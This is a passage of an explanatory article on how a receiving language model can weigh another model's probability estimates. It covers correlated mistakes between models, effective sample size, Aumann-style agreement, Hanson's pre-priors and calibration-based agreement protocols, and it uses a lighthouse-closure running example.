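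The receiver may not know whether the reports share a source. If it thinks there is an even chance that they do, the probability of getting both reports is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.72, if the light closed before 1950. If it didn't, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.12. The odds are then 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. This is slightly closer to 0.80 than to 0.94, because reports with a common source agree more often, so the agreement makes a common source more likely.

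How far the receiver should change its belief depends on both the sender's accuracy and whether the two models make the same mistakes. If the receiver's probability is 0.80, agreement from a second source that is right only 70 percent of the time but makes its mistakes independently would raise it to 0.90, while agreement from one that is right 80 percent of the time but always makes the receiver's mistakes would leave it at 0.80. A recalibration map can't distinguish these cases because it covers only one model at a time.

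The receiver also needs to know where both models started. Let $O_0$ be the odds before either model considers its evidence about this lighthouse, and let $O_S$ and $O_R$ be the sender's and the receiver's odds afterwards. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are

$$O=\frac{O_S\,O_R}{O_0}.$$

If one in five lighthouses on that coast closed before 1950, $O_0$ is 1/4, and two probabilities of 0.8 combine to odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If four in five closed, both models may have given 0.8 without any evidence about this lighthouse, and the combined probability is still 0.80.

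### How often models make the same mistakes

Few developers release their training text, so researchers usually compare models' mistakes instead of the training text itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another set, pairs drawn from 71 models averaged 60%, compared with 33% at random.

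When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. But you can't always tell from models' names how much their mistakes overlap. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

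These rates leave out how often both models are wrong. The table shows why this matters for two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly.

| How the mistakes overlap | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Right when the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, random wrong options | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| Independent mistakes, popular wrong options | 4% | 60% | 96% |
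| Mistakes mostly on the same questions | 15% | 60% | 89% |
| Identical answers | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers both kinds of overlap and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Let $D$ be a set of questions, $O(x)$ the options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ the models' probabilities for option $o$. If each model picked an option at random according to its probabilities, the rate of agreement would be

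$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two unrelated models with these averages, which spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, would agree at a rate of

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

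The similarity score is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, if both averages are 0.8 and each question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.80 then gives a score of 0.42.

Two models can get a low score even when they have the same grounds for their answers. Suppose two copies of a model give "yes" a probability of 0.8 on every question in a yes-no test, and "yes" is right 80 percent of the time. Their score is only 0.26, because the score treats each answer as a random draw from the model's probabilities, and two such draws often differ. Goel and colleagues also allow a version that gives each model's top option a probability of 1, which raises the copies' score to 1.

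Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models gave higher marks to answers from models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's written answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent to 41). A receiver that estimates a sender's accuracy by comparing the sender's answers with its own beliefs will therefore tend to overrate senders similar to itself, which add the least new information.

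Both chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally plausible. When one is much more plausible than the others, models may choose it even if their training texts have nothing in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' responses to estimate how plausible the wrong answers are. But this correction also removes mistakes that all the models share. If all 38 models in the paper had learned the lighthouse date from the same travel article, a pair could score close to zero even though their agreement about the date would add no evidence.

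They also tried to predict shared mistakes without looking at training text. They took two models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them together, since texts with similar sequences compress better together. On ten separate benchmarks, models whose text differed more shared fewer mistakes, after controls for similarity of meaning and for accuracy. The average rank correlation was only −0.22, so the method might help a developer shortlist a second model but can't establish how much a particular pair's mistakes overlap.

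Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of them, while the best model scored 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option, though this figure may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed.

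Weak models explain part of the vote's shortfall, since the least accurate one scored only 57.7 percent. But unequal accuracy can't explain all of it, because 15 models that each matched the average accuracy of about 75 percent and made independent mistakes would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote, and with four options some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

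### The effective number of models

For numerical estimates, a single correlation shows how many independent models a group is worth. Suppose $M$ models make errors that average zero, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left(M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\bigl(1+(M-1)\rho\bigr).$$

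The average of $N$ independent models would have variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

With 15 models and a correlation of 0.65, this is 15/10.1, or about 1.5. Adding more models can't raise it above 1/0.65, or about 1.54.

A correlation of 0.65 between models' errors is realistic for some questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models questions that call for rough estimates and measured the errors in orders of magnitude. After limiting the influence of extreme values, they found that the models' average errors on each question had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between models. The errors in two single answers had a correlation of 0.591 if the answers came from different models and 0.906 if they came from the same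 one. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth only about 1.1 independent answers.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities if we idealize each model's log odds as a noisy measurement of the truth, with normally distributed errors of equal size. Starting from even odds, the receiver should add up the log odds and divide by $1+(M-1)\rho$. If two models both give odds of 4 to 1, the receiver should arrive at 16 to 1 when the correlation $\rho$ is 0 and 4 to 1 when it is 1, as in the example of the two reports. When $\rho$ is 0.65, the result is about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.84.

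The formula for the effective number assumes equally accurate models, the same correlation for every pair, and a simple average judged by its squared error. The models on the Colombian law test differed widely in accuracy. The formula also assumes that the errors average zero, but all the models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment tended to overestimate, and averaging their answers didn't reduce this shared bias.

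When accuracy differs, the receiver should weight the estimates. If the receiver's typical error is $\sigma_R$ and the sender's is $\sigma_S$, the weight on the sender's estimate that minimizes the squared error is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_R^2-\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_S^2-2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S}.$$

The weight on the sender's estimate is positive only if $\rho$, the correlation between the two models' errors, is less than $\sigma_R/\sigma_S$, the ratio of the receiver's typical error to the sender's. If the sender's errors are typically twice as large as the receiver's, the weight falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5, and the receiver gains nothing from the sender's estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results fit this. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of each model, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly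 better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

The correlation depends on the questions as well as the models. For a small set of questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation between single answers from different models was only 0.368. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could produce correlated errors. They tested models with at most 72 billion weights and switched off extended reasoning, so a developer would have to measure the correlation again for other models and subjects.

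### When two reasoners must agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

*Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) gives a formal version in which each person's evidence divides the possible states of the world into groups of states that the person can't tell apart. If the two probabilities are common knowledge, there is a set of states that contains the true one, consists of whole groups for both people, and has the same two probabilities throughout. The sender gives the event probability $p$ in every one of its groups in this set, so the event's prior probability within the whole set is also $p$. The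 same argument for the receiver, whose probability is $q$, gives $q$. They started with the same prior, so $p=q$.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that two people can disagree and know that they disagree without this being common knowledge. Suppose that four histories of the lighthouse are equally likely, and that it closed before 1950 in histories 1 and 4. The sender can tell only whether the true history is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. The receiver can tell only whether it is history 4. If history 1 is true, the sender assigns the closure a probability of 1/2 and the receiver assigns it 1/3.

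The two models can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities. The receiver learns nothing when the sender first says 1/2, because the sender would say that in any history. The receiver then says 1/3, which rules out history 4, where it would have said 1. If the sender had narrowed the truth down to histories 3 and 4, it would now know that the truth was history 3 and say 0. The sender says 1/2 again, and this unchanged answer is evidence that lets the receiver rule out history 3 and move to 1/2 as well.

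Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that such conversations can be short. With a common prior, agents can get within $\varepsilon$ of each other with high probability after exchanging on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, however much each of them knows. To see why, suppose one agent states an estimate $a$ and the other replies with $b$, having taken $a$ into account. Since $b$ is the expected value of the outcome $y$ given everything the second agent knows,

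$$\mathbb{E}[(a-y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(b-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2].$$

If the two estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $\delta$, the reply reduces the expected squared error by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. When outcomes are between 0 and 1, that error is too, so at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ replies can reduce it by this much. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 replies.

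Two models can agree on a probability without having pooled their information. Suppose they are estimating whether a harbour light was lit. The sender has the harbour log's entry, "1", but not the code that shows whether "1" meant lit or dark. The receiver has the code but not the entry. If all the possibilities are equally likely, both models give a probability of 0.5 and agree at once, although the entry and the code together would settle the question. The sender would have to pass on its evidence as well as its probability. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent case with two random bits.

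Aumann's conditions are also demanding. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points out that the proof uses assumptions missing from the usual statement of the theorem, such as common knowledge that both people update by the rules of conditional probability. The coin experiments give little reason to assume this about language models. Common knowledge is less of an obstacle, because Pacuit and Yang report a weaker theorem in which a high degree of shared belief can replace it. If the shared belief has a strength of 0.9, the two people's probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. But this version still requires a common prior.

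### Priors that came from training data

It may seem that two rational agents can simply have different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that this requires them to disagree about where their priors came from. He imagines that each agent also has a *pre-prior*, which covers both events in the world and which priors the agents will get. If $q_i$ is agent $i$'s pre-prior, consistency requires

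$$q_i(E\mid\text{the agents' priors are }p_1,\dots,p_n)=p_i(E).$$

As *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* puts it, an agent should treat the details of its own creation like an update on evidence. It must then believe that its prior would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different, and that differences in the other agents' priors carry no further information about those events. Two agents who agree about how both priors arose can't each believe this about their own prior.

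In the earlier lighthouse example, observers A and B had differently filtered archives, which led them to probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2 that the next lighthouse on the same coast had lost its keepers. Suppose both observers know that a coin toss decided who got which filter. If the coin had landed the other way, A would have given 0.2, although the coast would have been the same. A therefore can't treat the whole 0.8 as information about the coast.

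Unlike a coin toss, training data contain evidence. If the receiver learned about the closure from four newspaper reports that the sender never saw, the receiver has private information, and the sender should move towards the receiver's view once it is told this. But part of the difference between two models may come from how often websites copied a page, what a filter removed or which random weights training started from. Neither model has a reason to give more weight to its own share of these accidents than to the other's. So two models that take into account that their beliefs came from training data have a reason to keep the part of each belief that reflects evidence and discount the rest, but no general reason to converge on the average of their answers.

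A model may be unable to separate these parts, since its only information about its own training comes from its training text or its prompt. The people who run the models may know more. They might find, for instance, that the receiver was trained on the harbour archives and the sender wasn't, which would be a good reason to give the receiver's view more weight. Hanson thinks that someone without such a reason has no basis for considering their own prior more accurate.

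One objection is that some origins are bad. A contributor to *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* suspects that being born in the Dark Ages would have given him many irrational beliefs, and says that this alternative self would have been mistaken. Hanson replies that someone who thinks this way isn't pre-rational in his sense, and that his argument concerns people who commonly believe that none of them is crazy. So the argument doesn't require a receiving model to move towards the sender if it has good evidence that the sender's training text was full of copies of an error. That evidence has to be about the text, because the sender's disagreement about the lighthouse doesn't by itself show that its sources were bad.

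### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers discuss a related problem about *peers*, people who have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, $43 and $45. Christensen defends a *conciliatory* view, on which both should become much less confident. If each friend is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, each has only a 47 to 50 percent chance of being right when they disagree.

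Conciliatory philosophers usually add that neither friend may dismiss the other's answer by relying on the disputed calculation. Such a rule is useful because a receiver that treats every disagreement as the sender's mistake could never learn that it was wrong. The models that gave higher marks to similar models illustrate this risk.

Thomas Kelly has defended a more *steadfast* view, on which someone who assessed the evidence correctly may be entitled to keep their conclusion. If two people misjudge weak evidence and arrive at confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, meeting at 0.8 doesn't make 0.8 reasonable, because what the evidence supports still matters. Another objection to the conciliatory view is that philosophers disagree about it, so its supporters seem committed to becoming less sure of it.

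For two models, the better policy depends on whether anyone can recheck the evidence. If both read the same harbour log and the receiver finds the line that the sender misread, the receiver should keep its answer. If both rely on training text that neither can consult, the receiver has no evidence to cite beyond its own answer, so it should compare their records on similar questions. Even then, averaging their probabilities is often wrong. If two models each assign a probability of 0.8 based on independent evidence, both should move up to 0.94.

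### Protocols that don't need a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces Aumann's assumption of full Bayesian rationality with calibration, which a developer can test. Roughly, the receiver's replies must be calibrated both overall and among the cases where the sender has just given a particular estimate. The equation for the squared error depends only on this property, so large disagreements still can't continue for long. The guarantee covers averages over many questions, and it doesn't ensure that the two sides pool their information.

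In Collina and colleagues' protocol, the sender and receiver take turns predicting the same outcomes without showing each other their evidence. Their final predictions can be about as accurate as the best predictor in a chosen class that uses both sides' evidence, such as the best weighted sum. This works if, whenever both sides' evidence together would improve the predictions, at least one side's evidence would also improve them somewhat on its own. The harbour log and its code violate this condition because each is useless without the other.

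In the main version of the protocol, both sides learn the true answer after every question and use it to improve their later replies. This suits daily forecasts, or lighthouses with good records. The guarantee would apply to the lighthouse whose records burned only if that lighthouse resembled the cases the models had practised on.

Other protocols show what the common prior was saving. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, allows two agents to start with different priors over $D$ possible states. For a single task, they approximately agree with high probability after on the order of

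$$D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. The first term grows quickly, because 30 yes-or-no facts already allow over a billion states. This protocol also assumes that the agents know which states each of them can initially distinguish, which nobody knows about two language models.

Agents may also agree too early for their agreement to be useful. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, construct problems in which two agents immediately agree on an action, although a short exchange would have led them to a much better one. Waiting for an agreement that further messages won't overturn can take longer than sending all the evidence. Their method efficiently finds short, useful messages whenever very short ones exist, but it requires knowing how likely each combination of the agents' evidence is.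 For two separately trained models, this would again require a good estimate of the overlap.

Ordinary debate between language models has none of these guarantees. Fortuna and Bertalanič had groups of five copies of a model exchange estimates and revise them twice. The spread of answers within a group fell by 93 percent, but the error shared by all answers to a question hardly changed. Overall accuracy improved slightly, but no more than when the models revised their estimates without seeing any others. Reading shared reasoning traces also led models to agree on wrong answers. A developer should therefore measure the overlap before the models communicate, because agreement afterwards may come from the exchange.

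### What to estimate for a pair of models

The most direct method is to ask both models the same questions separately and count how often the claim is true for each combination of answers. Suppose that for 120 well-documented lighthouses, both models give a probability of about 0.8 that the lighthouse closed before 1950, and 102 of them did. For a similar lighthouse, a receiver that gives 0.8 should then move to about 0.85 when it learns that the sender also gives 0.8. The standard error of this estimate is about 3 percentage points. The count already accounts for any sources the models share.

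This takes many questions, because five levels of confidence for each model make 25 combinations. With less data, the developer can estimate these quantities separately:

| Quantity | How to estimate it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the claim | Ask both models about observations, such as whether ships saw the light in 1953 | Whether the two probabilities concern the same claim |
| Starting odds | Find the share of comparable lighthouses that closed before 1950 | How much evidence each model's 0.8 represents |
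| Accuracy at each level of confidence | Test each model on the same subject, in the same language and with the same instructions | How strongly each answer counts |
| Shared mistakes | Count how often both models are wrong, and how often they give the same wrong answer, before they communicate | How much their agreement adds |
| Size and correlation of numerical errors | Compare both models' estimates with known values | The weight on the sender's estimate |
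| Shared sources | Search the prompts and any released training text, and group copies together | Which reports count only once |
| Weight of each belief | Give both models the same new evidence and compare how far they move | How firmly the receiver should hold the combined belief |
| The receiver's response to the sender | Vary the probability in the sender's message and record the receiver's answer | Whether the receiver moves too far or not far enough |
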